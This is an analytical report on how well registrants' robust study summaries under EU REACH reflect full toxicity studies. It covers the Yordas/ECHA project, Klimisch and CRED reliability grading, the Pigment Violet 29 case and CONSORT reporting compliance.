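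When Yordas examined the completeness rules in 2022, the rules for the test material covered only its identity, not its purity or stability. A missing answer about an environmental test's validity criteria caused no error. The automated rules would therefore not have stopped the thin fish entry for either gap, and they could not have detected that its LC50 was wrong.

After granting registrations, ECHA puts some of them through a compliance check, in which assessors judge the studies themselves. If something is missing, ECHA usually tells the registrant in a draft decision or notification letter, and evaluators in the survey said this generally leads to a better summary. Some evaluators prefer to ask for the full report straight away, because a revised summary may still lack what they need. Others have contacted authors informally. In most of those cases the full report lacked the information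 too, so they rejected the study.

An evaluator may request the full report only to confirm that the study exists and that its data are valid, so a request doesn't always mean that the summary was poor. But authors told ECHA's interviewers that they often received such requests without specific questions, which left them unsure whether their summaries were good enough.

### What users said and what ECHA's project recommended

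In October and November 2021, ECHA and Yordas sent the survey to more than 10,000 people. Of these, 160 (roughly 1.5%) replied, and Yordas interviewed 15 of them. About half of the respondents were authors and 56 were evaluators. Yordas argued that the replies were representative, but people with strong views on robust summaries were probably more likely to answer, so the results are better evidence of what problems exist than of how common they are.

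Most evaluators said they needed the full report less than half of the time. They had the most confidence in summaries of physical and chemical properties. For harm to the body as a whole, such as damage to organs or reproduction, 48% considered summaries insufficient for drawing conclusions and 43% considered them sufficient. Only 4% were completely confident they could find the right figures for a safe exposure level without the full report, and 21% were not at all confident. Evaluators most often needed the full report for the longest and most complex studies, such as those on cancer and reproduction. Robust summaries therefore seem least adequate for the studies in which a mistake could matter most. The most common reasons for requesting a full report were missing details about the effects, the examinations, the test material and the dosing.

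Some respondents wanted registrants to always attach the full report, while others objected that this would defeat the purpose of a summary and could expose confidential information. Some also suggested that the testing laboratory should write the summary, because its staff know the study and would not have to copy data from somebody else's report.

The final report mostly proposes changes to how people write and check summaries. It recommends that a second, more experienced person review each summary against a written procedure, and that authors have access to training. It also recommends that the Validation Assistant check more fields, including the purity of the test material, the methods and the conclusion. Review and additional validation rules each accounted for 22% of the remedies that Yordas suggested for harmful shortcomings, compared with 2% for changes to the OECD templates. The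 proposed template changes are small, such as extra fields for individual test data and a reminder to report validity criteria.

The case for review is fairly good, because the summaries Yordas wrote under such a procedure had fewer shortcomings than the registrants' versions. The case for more validation rules is weaker. Yordas argues that the rules work because it found fewer harmful shortcomings in blocks that already had rules, but some of those blocks also contain the simplest facts, such as the report's title, which may explain some of the difference.

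Summaries submitted under the EU's separate law on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poisons, also pose a problem for this argument. They go through no automated completeness check, yet in toxicology their rate of harmful shortcomings was 0.4%, compared with 23% for REACH summaries, according to the final report. The samples included only 11 biocide summaries and 26 REACH summaries, and may not have been typical. The people who write biocide summaries may also be better trained. But the authorities evaluate every biocide application before they approve it, and Yordas suggests this could explain some of the difference. If so, ECHA might gain more from having its assessors read more REACH summaries than from adding rules to the software.

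## Judging a study from its report

An assessor who has read a summary or a full study report must decide how far to trust the study and whether it is relevant to the question. Under REACH, the registrant grades the study first, and the authorities may later disagree. The grade largely determines which studies count.

### The four Klimisch categories

The usual grades come from *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating the Quality* (1997), in which H. J. Klimisch and two colleagues at the chemical company BASF sorted studies into four categories.

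| Category | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 1. Reliable without restriction | The study followed an accepted test guideline, preferably under GLP, or used a closely comparable method |
| 2. Reliable with restriction | The study departed from a guideline, or no guideline covers it, but it is well documented and scientifically acceptable |
| 3. Not reliable | The substance interfered with the measurements, the animals or the route of exposure were unsuitable, or the method was unacceptable |
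| 4. Not assignable | The source gives too few experimental details, as in a short abstract or a textbook |

According to a consultant's guide by Little Pro (2018), generally only a study in category 1 or 2 can meet a data requirement by itself. Studies in the other two categories can support a conclusion or contribute to the weight of evidence. A booklet on the website of CHEMEXCIL, an Indian export council for chemicals, advises that only studies in categories 1 and 2 should normally qualify for financial compensation, so a company that owns a study has a reason to prefer category 2 to category 3.

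Categories 1 to 3 are verdicts on a study, while category 4 means that the report contains too little for the assessor to reach one. The one-sentence version of the invented rat study belongs in category 4. With the longer version, an assessor could move the study into any of the other three categories. An assessor can ask for the full report of a category 4 study, which may turn out to be excellent. If a study is in category 3 because its method was unacceptable, a fuller report won't help, and the assessor needs a different study.

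The original definitions blur this distinction. Category 3, as quoted in the booklet, also includes work "the documentation of which is not sufficient for assessment", so a thin report could go into either category. The European definition of reliability has the same problem. As quoted by the OECD, it covers "the inherent quality of a test report or publication", including how clearly the report describes the procedure. An assessor who follows this wording could mark down a sound experiment for being badly written up.

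### CRED and SciRAP

Critics of the Klimisch method wanted a list of explicit questions. A group of European researchers and regulators produced one, CRED, for tests on aquatic life. *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)* (Kase, Korkaric and colleagues, 2016) compares it with the Klimisch method, which has 12 to 14 reliability criteria for such tests and none for relevance. CRED has 20 questions on reliability and 13 on relevance, as well as 50 reporting criteria for scientists writing up a study. It covers all 37 items that the OECD expects a report to contain, while the Klimisch method covers 14.

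The reliability questions cover the test substance, the organisms, the exposure and the statistics. They include whether the concentrations were low enough for the substance to dissolve and whether there are enough data to check the calculations. The relevance questions include whether the species suits the environment under assessment and whether the effect matters for a whole population.

For each question, the assessor answers "fulfilled", "not fulfilled", "not applicable" or "not reported", and gives a reason. The "not reported" option lets the assessor separate a gap in the report from a fault in the study on each item. The assessor then weighs the answers, without a formula, and chooses one of the four Klimisch grades. CRED still includes questions about GLP and test guidelines, but labels them as of minor importance for reliability.

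Science in Risk Assessment and Policy (SciRAP), a web-based tool for assessing toxicity studies, goes further in separating the report from the study. It has 30 criteria for how well a report describes an animal study and 18 for how well the laboratory designed and carried it out, according to Waspe, Bui and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating reliability and risk of bias of in vivo animal data*. The assessor marks each criterion as fulfilled, partially fulfilled, not fulfilled or not determined. The tool then scores each list separately and shows strengths and weaknesses in a colour profile. A study gets no automatic credit for following GLP. The one-sentence rat study would fail almost every reporting criterion, and an assessor would have to mark nearly all the method criteria "not determined".

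SciRAP's developers did not intend people to use the scores without the colour profile, and set no thresholds for turning the scores into grades. Others have set their own. For example, *Assessment of the endocrine disrupting properties of bisphenol AF*, a case study of a chemical related to BPA, treats a study as reliable if it scores at least 75 out of 100 for methods, partially reliable from 60 to 74 and unreliable below 60. If all 18 criteria have equal weight, a study that meets 17 of them scores 94, even if it fails the one that requires untreated animals. An assessor can give important criteria more weight, but has to decide beforehand which ones are important.

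### One study under two methods

In an invented study, a contract laboratory follows OECD Test Guideline 211 and keeps water fleas for 21 days in water containing substance Z, which dissolves only up to 0.05 mg/L. The laboratory tests five concentrations (0.01, 0.032, 0.1, 0.32 and 1 mg/L). The fleas have as many young at every concentration as in clean water, so the report gives 1 mg/L as a concentration without effect.

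A busy assessor using the Klimisch method would probably put this study in category 1 and give the reason as "GLP guideline study". An assessor using CRED has to answer questions such as these.

| CRED question | What the report contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the laboratory use a guideline method? | OECD 211 | Fulfilled |
| Did it work under GLP? | Yes, with a certificate | Fulfilled |
| Did the test meet its validity criteria? | One of ten control fleas died, and the others averaged 92 young | Fulfilled |
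| Were there suitable controls? | Clean water, and water with solvent only | Fulfilled |
| Is the substance's purity known? | 99.1% | Fulfilled |
| Did the fleas come from a trustworthy source? | No information | Not reported |
| Were the concentrations low enough to dissolve? | Three of the five were above 0.05 mg/L | Not fulfilled |
| Do chemical analyses confirm the concentrations throughout the test? | The laboratory analysed the water on the first day only | Not fulfilled |

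Even if the study satisfies the other 12 questions, for a total of 17 out of 20, the assessor should reject the figure of 1 mg/L. At most 0.05 mg/L of substance Z could dissolve, so the fleas were exposed to no more than a twentieth of that concentration in dissolved form. Category 3 is the natural grade for that result. A more lenient assessor might choose category 2 and accept only that the substance did no harm at the highest concentration that can dissolve. Even that conclusion is risky, because the substance might have broken down or stuck to the glass after the first day.

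The Klimisch and CRED verdicts differ because of solubility. Both methods mention that solubility can affect a result, but only CRED requires an answer about it. If the only problem had been that the report did not mention any water analyses, the answer would have been "not reported". Category 4 would then be the better grade, since the laboratory may have measured the water every week and left the figures out.

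### The CRED ring test

Kase and colleagues tested the two methods in a ring test, an exercise in which many people evaluate the same material independently. The 75 assessors came from 12 countries and worked for regulators, consultancies, and companies including Bayer and BASF. In late 2012, 62 of them graded studies with the Klimisch method, and in spring 2013, 54 graded studies with a draft of CRED. Each assessor received two of eight studies in each round, and no one received the same study twice.

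The assessors were much stricter with CRED. They put 26% of their evaluations in the two usable categories, compared with 53% under the Klimisch method, and 20% in "not assignable", compared with 6%.

To measure agreement on a study, Kase and colleagues took the share of assessors who chose the most popular of categories 1 to 3 and subtracted the average share of the other two. This gives 100% if everyone agrees and zero if the assessors split evenly among the three. Average agreement was 45% under the Klimisch method and 56% under CRED. Agreement was higher under CRED for five studies and lower for three, and they describe the improvement as only a trend.

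Even that may be generous, because the measure ignores everyone who chose "not assignable", a much larger group under CRED. The supplement to *Criteria for Reporting and Evaluating ecotoxicity Data (CRED)* (2016) gives the results for each study. Counting all four categories, two randomly chosen assessors of the same study would have picked the same category about 44% of the time under the Klimisch method and 39% under CRED. On whether a study was usable (categories 1 and 2) or not (3 and 4), they would have agreed about 59% of the time under Klimisch and 62% under CRED. The ring test therefore gives little reason to think that CRED makes assessors agree more.

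It gives better evidence that CRED makes assessors notice more. In a study of algae and the insecticide deltamethrin, the insecticide concentrations were higher than water can dissolve, as in the invented study. Of the 17 assessors who used the Klimisch method, only one mentioned this, and still graded the study as reliable with restrictions. Six of the ten who used CRED graded it as not reliable, and nearly all of those six gave solubility as a reason.

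In the most informative comparison, the assessors received the same experiment, on zebrafish and the hormone estrone, as both a company's GLP report and a scientific journal article.

| Document | Judged usable under Klimisch | Judged usable under CRED |
|---|---|---|
| GLP report | 9 of 9 assessors | 7 of 19 |
| Journal article | 8 of 12 | 6 of 13 |

The GLP report was rated higher than the article on the same data under the Klimisch method, but not under CRED, where assessors criticised its dosing, missing solvent controls and uneven numbers of fish. Three of the 13 who read the article with CRED rated it "not assignable", compared with none of the 19 who read the full report, presumably because the report included details that the article left out. The groups were small and made up of different people, so the exact figures mean little, but critics of the Klimisch method had predicted this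 pattern.

Nobody knew the right answers, so the test does not show that the CRED verdicts were more accurate. Stricter grades are an improvement only if the rejected studies were bad. The organisers had also picked some of the eight studies because regulators were already arguing over them, so assessors might agree more about ordinary studies under either method. Assessors were confident or very confident about reliability in 80% of evaluations with CRED, compared with 60% with the Klimisch method. But they agreed with each other hardly any more with CRED, so their confidence is weak evidence that they were right.

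The draft was also harsher than the final version because it labelled most of the criteria as critical, a label the final version dropped. A study that failed any critical criterion was supposed to go straight into category 3. Kase and colleagues think this rule had little influence because the participants preferred their own judgement. The data partly support them. In one evaluation, a study met 90% of the criteria but was graded "not reliable", while in another, a study met 47% and was graded "reliable with restrictions". Kase and two co-authors had helped to develop CRED, so an independent group should repeat the test with the final version.

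### How registrants justify their grades

The assessors in the ring test were volunteers who knew that someone would compare their answers. Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues (2018) looked at what companies write when they grade the studies in their own registrations. They took 349 summaries of repeated-dose toxicity studies, covering 60 substances, from ECHA's public database. The companies had put 31% in category 1, 48% in category 2, 10% in category 3 and 11% in category 4.

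Of the 107 summaries in category 1, 105 mentioned GLP, test guidelines or both in their justifications, and 70 of those gave no other reason. Only seven of the 107 came from publications, and just one of those was identifiably academic research. One registrant wrote that an audit of an older, pre-GLP study had found no problems, but still put the study in category 2 because it had not followed GLP or OECD guidelines. The audit should arguably have counted for more than the missing label, since an audit checks the study itself.

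Many of the other reasons were too vague to check. Registrants wrote phrases such as "acceptable for assessment" or "basic data given", and three gave no reason. Only 43 of the 349 summaries (12%) explicitly linked the reason to the grade. Category 2 is for studies with some restriction, but fewer than half of the summaries in it mentioned one, and only 47 of the 167 specified what it was. Nine summaries in category 1 mentioned possible or minor restrictions, although that category is for studies without any. A reader can't tell from such entries whether another toxicologist would have given the same grade.

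Some registrants also treated poor reporting as poor science. Of the 35 summaries in category 3, 16 cited insufficient documentation or data, which is normally a reason for category 4. Others confused reliability with relevance, and in four cases gave a study category 2 partly because it concerned a similar chemical rather than the registered one. ECHA's guidance encouraged this by capping such studies at category 2, even though a chemical's suitability as a stand-in doesn't affect how well the laboratory did its work.

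One substance, the plasticiser DEHP, accounted for 85 of the 349 summaries in the sample and for 21 of the 35 in category 3, so the figures for that category mostly reflect a single registration. Ingre-Khans and colleagues chose the substances to explore the system and did not claim that they represent all registrations. They examined the reasons given for the grades but did not check whether the grades were right, which would have required the full studies. When ECHA's project on robust summaries did return to the full studies, some grades changed. A GLP study may well deserve category 1 even if the registrant gives a poor reason for it. But a third party has to rely on that reason, and "GLP guideline study" would describe the flawed water-flea test as accurately as it would a sound one.

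### The case for and against Klimisch

The Klimisch method has survived partly because nearly everyone in the field knows it. Over 80% of the assessors in the first round of the ring test had used it before. ECHA recommends it to registrants, and assessors in one country can understand a grade given in another. It also works for almost any kind of study, whereas CRED covers only tests on aquatic life. Its preference for GLP studies is partly justified too, because a GLP study should at least have records to inspect.

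Speed is a fairly weak reason to prefer the Klimisch method to CRED. In the ring test, about three-quarters of the assessors finished within an hour using the Klimisch method, compared with about two-thirds using CRED, which was new to them. The difference is small for one study but would add up for an authority with thousands to read. A registrant who just writes "GLP guideline study" saves far more time, but only by skipping most of the evaluation.

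The method has few criteria, offers no guidance on relevance and makes it easy to accept a GLP study without looking for flaws. Its grades also don't show why assessors disagree. If one assessor gives the water-flea study a 1 and another gives it a 3, a reader can't tell from the numbers that they differ over solubility. With CRED, the second assessor's answer about solubility would be on file, and the first could look up the solubility of substance Z and concede or object. Probably the best argument for criteria is that they let a third party see what assessors disagree about, even if assessors disagree roughly as often as before.

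Different structured tools also seem to lead experienced users to similar conclusions. Waspe and colleagues applied SciRAP and an EPA tool to the same nine animal studies and found no major differences in the conclusions. Nine studies are too few to establish that the tools generally agree, and the team included people from the institutions that developed them. The EPA tool separately rates a study's sensitivity, meaning whether the study could have detected an effect at all. Such a rating would have helped in the bisphenol A dispute.

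### Where non-standard studies now stand

The OECD's 2025 guidance on research data agrees with the critics on most of these points. It says that following a standard test guideline can make a study more reliable, but that a study should not have to follow one to be considered. It criticises the Klimisch criteria for heavily promoting standard guidelines while giving little help with evaluating studies. Developers of both CRED and SciRAP sat on the expert group that wrote the guidance, so its preference for explicit criteria is not surprising.

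Regulators already rely heavily on non-standard studies. The guidance cites an analysis of the assessments behind REACH restrictions, in which 58% of the key studies were non-standard, and 77% of those had at least one academic author. A system that downgraded such studies by default could therefore miss evidence that regulators have needed to restrict a chemical.

The guidance asks assessors to judge each result in a study separately, because a laboratory may have weighed its rats properly but made mistakes in measuring hormones. They should look for faults in the methods, rather than just check whether the report mentions each item. It also reports that experts increasingly discourage numerical scores, since a single total doesn't show in which direction a study's flaws might have biased the result, and it implies more precision than expert judgement can provide. The same caution would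 apply to totals from AI reporting checklists such as STREAM. Another regulator can often reuse a judgement of reliability, but has to judge relevance again for each new question.

If a study is graded "not assignable", assessors may ask the authors for missing information or raw data, but the OECD warns that doing this routinely could take too long. Without it, assessors may give the study less weight or exclude it from the assessment. A good experiment published in a short article can therefore be treated the same way as one graded "not reliable".

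Better reports would avoid some of these losses. The existing OECD templates suit guideline studies but lack fields that non-guideline research needs, according to a September 2025 EPA presentation, *OECD Harmonised Templates (OHTs) for reporting non-guideline research data (OHTR)*. A follow-up project is now developing a template for this research that can be used in programs like IUCLID.

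## Checking chemical summaries against the full studies

An assessor who grades a study from its summary has to assume that the summary matches the study. Checking this requires both documents, which few people outside the companies have. The best evidence comes from ECHA's project on robust summaries, in which the agency gave full studies to the consultancy Yordas. ECHA says it commissioned the work partly because some stakeholders had raised concerns about the summaries' reliability.

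### How Yordas made the comparison

ECHA supplied 103 full studies from its database, all in Klimisch category 1 or 2, the grades that key studies normally have. For each kind of test, Yordas asked for six studies, including at least two journal articles and four laboratory reports. ECHA's database had no exact match for 38 of the 103 combinations Yordas wanted, so Yordas relaxed some lesser criteria, such as the type of substance. Yordas aimed for variety rather than a random sample, so its percentages don't apply to the whole database.

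Yordas first wrote a procedure for summarising a study, based on ECHA's manual, the OECD templates and its own experience of preparing registrations. Six of its authors tested a draft by each summarising the same four studies. Their reviewers found a fair number of mistakes. Of the six summaries of one water-flea test, two mentioned departures from the guideline without describing them, two gave the wrong type of water, and one misidentified the test's design. Several summaries of a 13-week rat study lacked full dose-response tables.

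After revising the procedure, Yordas's consultants summarised all 103 studies, and reviewers checked their work. ECHA withheld the registrants' summaries of the same studies until this was done, which was a good precaution because the consultants couldn't borrow from those summaries or tailor their own to look better in comparison.

### The score

A reviewer compared each summary with the full study, field by field. A correct entry scored 1, even if it was slightly misplaced, as long as a reader would easily find it. Information in the wrong part of the summary scored 0.5. An incomplete entry scored 0.5 or 0, at the reviewer's discretion, and a blank or wrong one scored 0. The summary's overall score was the average of its field scores, as a percentage.

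Suppose a summary has 20 fields, of which 14 are correct, two are incomplete, three are blank and one is wrong. If the incomplete entries score 0.5 each, the total is 14 + 1 = 15 out of 20, or 75%. A stricter reviewer who gave them 0 would get 70%.

The score gives every field the same weight. A summary with 15 correct fields and five blank ones also scores 75%, whether the blanks include the month the study began or the number of animals in each group. For each shortcoming, the reviewer therefore also assessed whether someone would need the full report to resolve it, and whether it could affect the interpretation of the results or the conclusion about the hazard. These answers are more useful than the score, although they too depend on the reviewer's judgement.

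### What Yordas found

The table gives the results for the registrants' summaries. A harmful shortcoming is one that could affect the interpretation or the conclusion.

| Type of study | Summaries | Points needing the full report, per summary | Harmful shortcomings, per summary | Summaries with no harmful shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecotoxicology | 24 | 10.7 | 5.7 | 2 (8%) |
| Environmental fate | 20 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1 (5%) |
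| Human health | 37 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 18 (49%) |
| Physical and chemical properties | 24 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 6 (25%) |

The groups add up to 105 summaries, although ECHA supplied 103 studies, and the project's reports don't explain the difference. A separate count in ECHA's final report confirms the figures for human health and ecotoxicology, so the two extra summaries are probably in the other groups. Only 27 of the 105 summaries, about a quarter, had no harmful shortcoming, and the two extra summaries hardly change that share.

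Summaries of tests on wildlife and on how chemicals behave in the environment were clearly the worst. Some left out results tables that were in the laboratory's report. One summary of a test of how a chemical builds up in fish or other organisms gave the nominal concentration but not the measured one. The same omission made the invented fish entry in an earlier section so misleading.

The human health summaries did best, and among them, summaries of some of the most demanding studies did better than summaries of simple ones. Five of six summaries of developmental toxicity studies and four of six on cancer were free of harmful shortcomings, but none of the three on skin irritation were. This seems to contradict ECHA's survey, in which evaluators said they most often needed the full report for long and complex studies. Both findings may be right, because Yordas measured how well the template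 had been filled in, and an assessor judging a cancer study may want data on individual animals that even a well-completed template leaves out. The comparison also rests on only three to six summaries for each of these study types.

Blank fields made up nearly 60% of all shortcomings, and wrong and incomplete entries about 20% each. ECHA's report concludes that reducing blanks would improve the summaries most, which is true if every shortcoming counts equally. But a wrong entry is usually worse for an outside assessor, who can see that the validity criteria are blank and ask about them but has no reason to question a plausible wrong dose. Wrong entries made up 21% of the harmful shortcomings. The averages in the table imply about 365 harmful shortcomings, so about 100 summaries contained more than 70 harmful wrong entries.

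Yordas also changed the Klimisch score of 36 of the 103 studies after reading them in full, and put some of them in category 3. It then treated its own scores as correct, which is hard to justify because the procedure's own authors had scored the same journal article differently when they tried it out. In the CRED ring test, two assessors of the same study chose the same category less than half the time, so any second assessor might have changed as many scores as Yordas did. The changes are still a good reason to check a registrant's score before relying on it.

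### Whether the comparison was fair

Yordas wrote the procedure and the comparison summaries, and also did the scoring. It gave full marks to correct information entered "as per SOP", meaning according to its own procedure. Its summaries of ecotoxicology tests averaged between 95% and 97%, depending on the kind of test, while the registrants' averaged between 53% and 73%. Some of that gap came from the scoring method, because the registrants wrote their summaries before the procedure existed.

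Blank fields are an example. Where a laboratory's report lacked some detail, Yordas wrote "not specified" in its summary, while a registrant might have left the field empty. Only the registrant's summary then lost the point, although both contained the same information about the study. The blank makes the summary less clear, but it isn't an error in reporting the study.

Yordas says it also counted minor gaps because it was looking for things to improve. These included a missing batch number and an empty field for departures from the guideline when the laboratory had reported none. Even the category of harmful shortcomings was broad. It included leaving out the executive summary, which Yordas thought could affect how a reader interpreted the results. That seems doubtful if the results themselves are reported.

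The published figures also contradict each other. In ecotoxicology, the registrants' summaries averaged 10.7 points needing the full report, and Yordas's reportedly averaged 9.4 fewer, or 1.3. But an annex gives averages of 2.8 to 6.0 for Yordas's summaries of each kind of ecotoxicology test, and these can't average 1.3. The registrants did worse on either set of figures, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

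Other features of the design probably made the registrants look better. The sample excluded supporting studies and studies that registrants had graded as unreliable. Nearly all the summaries had also been through either ECHA's completeness check or the authorities' review of biocide applications.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much better Yordas's summaries were. It is better evidence of what was wrong with the registrants' summaries, because a problem such as a missing results table doesn't depend on who does the scoring. The ranking of the groups also seems fairly reliable, since the same contractor applied the same rules to all of them, although the templates differ between groups and longer ones leave more room for errors. To measure the difference in quality properly, reviewers from another organisation would have to score both sets of summaries without knowing who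 wrote them.

### The project's favourable verdict

ECHA's final report describes robust summaries as a trustworthy tool and finds "relatively few shortcomings" that affect the interpretation or the hazard conclusion. ChemLinked's 2023 repost of ECHA's material on the project has the same message in its title, *Robust study summaries effectively support hazard assessment*.

The final report is right that most shortcomings were minor. Its tables list roughly 950, of which a little under 40% were harmful. But an assessor relies on whole summaries, and the report's phrase "relatively few" seems hard to apply to those with harmful shortcomings. About three-quarters of summaries had at least one, and the average in environmental fate was nearly seven.

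The verdict is easier to defend if it is about the robust summary as a format. Yordas wrote summaries with few gaps from the same kinds of full report, mostly using the existing templates. This suggests the format can hold the information an assessor needs, at least as Yordas defined that need. The final report goes further and states that robust summaries can currently provide reliable information "with a high level of consistency". The registrants' summaries don't support that claim for ecotoxicology or environmental fate.

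Neither reading establishes whether a summary allows the independent assessment that the law requires. Yordas's reviewers judged only whether a shortcoming could affect a conclusion. ECHA could test this by giving assessors the summary alone, recording their conclusions, and then showing them the full study to count how many change them. If most of the harmful shortcomings would not change an assessor's conclusion, the favourable verdict may be justified.

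Yordas also had trouble explaining why some summaries were worse than others. It found no significant difference between summaries of laboratory reports and of journal articles, or between those of organic and inorganic substances. Each group had only 20 to 37 summaries, so the project could have detected only a fairly large difference. Yordas suggested inexperienced authors, poor use of guidance and a lack of review as possible causes, but had measured none of them.

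### What a third party can check

Yordas was not quite a third party, because it had a stake in how its own summaries compared. University researchers have made a smaller check without ECHA's help. In *Toxicity studies used in registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH)*, Ingre-Khans, Ågerstrand and colleagues (2019) compared 20 published toxicity studies with the summaries that registrants had submitted. The differences ranged from typing errors to missing information about a study's design, results or interpretation. Some of the omissions could have affected the risk assessment.

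Twenty studies are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the kinds of mistakes were similar to those Yordas found in a different sample. The two teams also had different interests. Ingre-Khans and colleagues criticized how REACH uses summaries and concluded that all the data behind a risk assessment should be open to examination, whereas Yordas worked for the agency that runs the system. Their agreement that registrants' summaries often leave things out is therefore more convincing than either result alone.

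Ingre-Khans and colleagues had to use published studies because outsiders can't get unpublished ones. *Transparency of chemical risk assessment data under REACH*, the 2016 study of 60 substances, found that 284 of the 523 sources that registrants cited for repeated-dose toxicity were companies' own reports or data that ECHA's website did not identify. If authors summarise unpublished reports less carefully because nobody can look them up, a check of published papers would miss it. Yordas found no difference between published and unpublished sources, which is mildly reassuring.

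An outsider who accepts the summaries may still be unable to follow how a registrant got from the study to a safe exposure level. The registrant usually takes a dose from a key study and divides it by assessment factors, which allow for uncertainties such as the difference between rats and people. For example, a no-effect dose of 100 mg/kg per day and an overall factor of 100 give a limit of 1 mg/kg per day. The 2016 study found 297 limits for 52 of the substances. The website gave the overall factor for 221 of them but the starting dose for only 64. A reader could recompute at most about a fifth of the limits, unless the dose appeared elsewhere in the registration.

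Some of the missing details are in the chemical safety report, which documents the company's safety assessment and which members of the public have to request from ECHA. In September 2014, the researchers requested the reports for nine substances. After corresponding with ECHA, they withdrew that request and asked for five instead. They described the process as slow and laborious. They had chosen many of the 60 substances to cover different levels of reporting, so the percentages describe that sample, not all registrations.

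### Missing data are a separate problem

Rates of compliance with REACH measure something different from the accuracy of study summaries, although critics and companies sometimes cite one as if it were the other. A registration can break the law by omitting a required test even if it summarises every study accurately, and it can misreport studies even if no required test is missing.

The 2016 study cites a screening by the German institute BfR of substances that companies make or import in large volumes. More than half lacked required information on at least one of the properties BfR examined. In a five-year report on REACH, also from 2016, ECHA found the quality of data insufficient in "a significant proportion" of registrations. These findings are a poor guide to the current rate of compliance because they are old, and by 2019 ECHA was receiving about 15,000 new or updated registrations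 a year.

Yordas's project can't provide a newer rate because it could only examine studies that existed. The completeness check can't provide one either. In 2019, it included a manual review of only about 30% of registrations and didn't assess the content.

Missing data can also be legal, because REACH lets a registrant omit a test for certain reasons, such as when people are not exposed to the substance in the way the test examines. In the 2016 study, registrants had done this for 37 of the 60 substances, with 62 omissions in total. For 35 of these, the stated category was just "other justification". The website doesn't automatically publish the explanation, so an outsider can't tell from the entry whether the omission was lawful.

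### Pigment Violet 29

In 2018, the US EPA used REACH summaries in a draft risk evaluation of Pigment Violet 29, a colouring chemical that was among the first ten it evaluated under the amended Toxic Substances Control Act. The main account of what followed is by Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that wanted the full studies made public. In *Industry deletions in PV29 study summaries should raise alarm bells*, he reports that the EPA at first withheld the studies as confidential business information. It instead offered the public the companies' summaries and said it had checked them against the studies.

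The draft gave the pigment's solubility in water as 0.01 mg/L. The EPA relied on this one value to dismiss several other concerns, since a chemical that barely dissolves is less likely to reach fish or drinking water in large amounts. The campaign group objected that two of the summaries gave different figures. The summary of a 1988 fish test listed 670 mg/L, which is 67,000 times higher, and the summary of a 1999 test of how readily the pigment breaks down listed less than 500 mg/L.

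When Denison later went back to ECHA's website, both figures were gone from the summaries. He compared these with copies the EPA had printed on 13 November 2018 and found no other changes. The website didn't indicate that the summaries had been altered. By then the EPA had responded to protests by releasing more of the studies, including the full reports of these two tests, one partly redacted. The full reports still contained both figures, on page 8 of one and page 7 of the other.

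Denison suspected that someone had removed the figures because his group had cited them. The timing fits, but he had no direct evidence of who did it or why. Christel Musset, ECHA's director of hazard assessment, replied below his article in May 2019 that the company had recently updated the registration at ECHA's request. She wrote that ECHA had "naturally not requested any data to be deleted" and that its requests had concerned the human health part of the registration. The two altered summaries were outside that review. Her replies explain why there was a new version, but not why the two figures were missing from it.

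The deleted figures don't prove that the EPA was wrong about solubility. The second, "less than 500 mg/L", is only an upper limit, so it is consistent with the EPA's value of 0.01 mg/L, although Denison presents it as up to 50,000 times higher. Only the 670 mg/L figure contradicts the EPA's value, and it may have been a mistake in the 1988 report.

Even so, the company should not have corrected the figure by deleting it. A summary is supposed to reflect the full report, which contained the figure. The company could have kept it and added a note explaining why it was unreliable. The figure was useful to an assessor even if it was wrong. If the laboratory believed that 670 mg of the pigment would dissolve in a litre of water when almost none would, the fish may have been exposed to far less than intended. The deltamethrin and water-flea examples concerned the same fault, and leaving out the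 figure makes it harder for an assessor to detect.

Musset also said that ECHA keeps every version of a registration and has tools for comparing them, but that it used those tools when it assessed a registration, not when a company submitted an update. Companies had to justify changes made in response to a formal evaluation decision. She mentioned no such requirement for other updates, though she said that "information should not be deleted". ECHA did not know how often such deletions occurred, and it was working on ways to show changes on its website.

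GLP requires a signed amendment when a laboratory corrects its final report, but the public summaries had no equivalent. Denison could prove the change only because a US agency happened to have saved the earlier version. To show that the figures came from the laboratories, he needed the full reports, which the EPA had released.

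## Compliance in medicine, animal research and auditing

Incomplete reports are common outside chemical regulation too. Medical researchers, animal researchers and auditors also have rules about what their reports or files must contain, and others have measured how often they comply. In animal research, a randomised experiment has tested one remedy for incomplete reporting.

### What CONSORT asks for

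In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a treatment and which get something else, such as a placebo. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a journal article about such a trial should contain. An accompanying diagram shows how many patients entered the trial, how many dropped out and how many the researchers analysed. An international group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published the first version in 1996. More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT.

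Many items concern specific ways a trial can go wrong. One item is allocation concealment, which means the doctors who enrol patients cannot find out which treatment the next patient will get. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo might hold back someone who is very ill, and the two groups would then differ from the start. Readers can't rule this out if an article mentions only that patients were assigned at random.

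*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version, which has 30 items, and lists what has changed since 2010. Under a new section on open science, authors must state where readers can find the trial's registration, its protocol (the plan written beforehand), the statistical analysis plan, the data on individual patients and the computer code. Authors must also disclose their conflicts of interest, explain how they looked for harms and handled missing data, and describe how patients actually received the treatment. They must report and explain any important change made after the trial began, such as adding an outcome they had not planned to analyse.

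CONSORT's item on data could let outsiders recompute a result as well as appraise the method. But it only governs what authors write, so an author who writes that nobody outside the company can have the data has arguably complied.

### Whether journal endorsement helps

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the main evidence, a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Articles in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete than articles in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were statistically significant. Articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately and about 60% more likely to explain how the researchers had chosen the number of patients. There was no difference in how well the two groups of articles described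 the treatments.

These figures are relative, so they don't show how complete the articles were. If 30% of articles in other journals described allocation concealment, an 81% increase would mean that only 54% did in endorsing journals. Absolute rates vary widely from item to item. *Characterization changes and research waste in randomized controlled trials* reports how many of 117 trials of treatments for acid reflux and hiatus hernia met each CONSORT item. About 94% described the treatment in enough detail for someone to repeat it, but only 66% explained the sample size and 61% adequately described the trial's design. This is one small field, and rates in others may differ.

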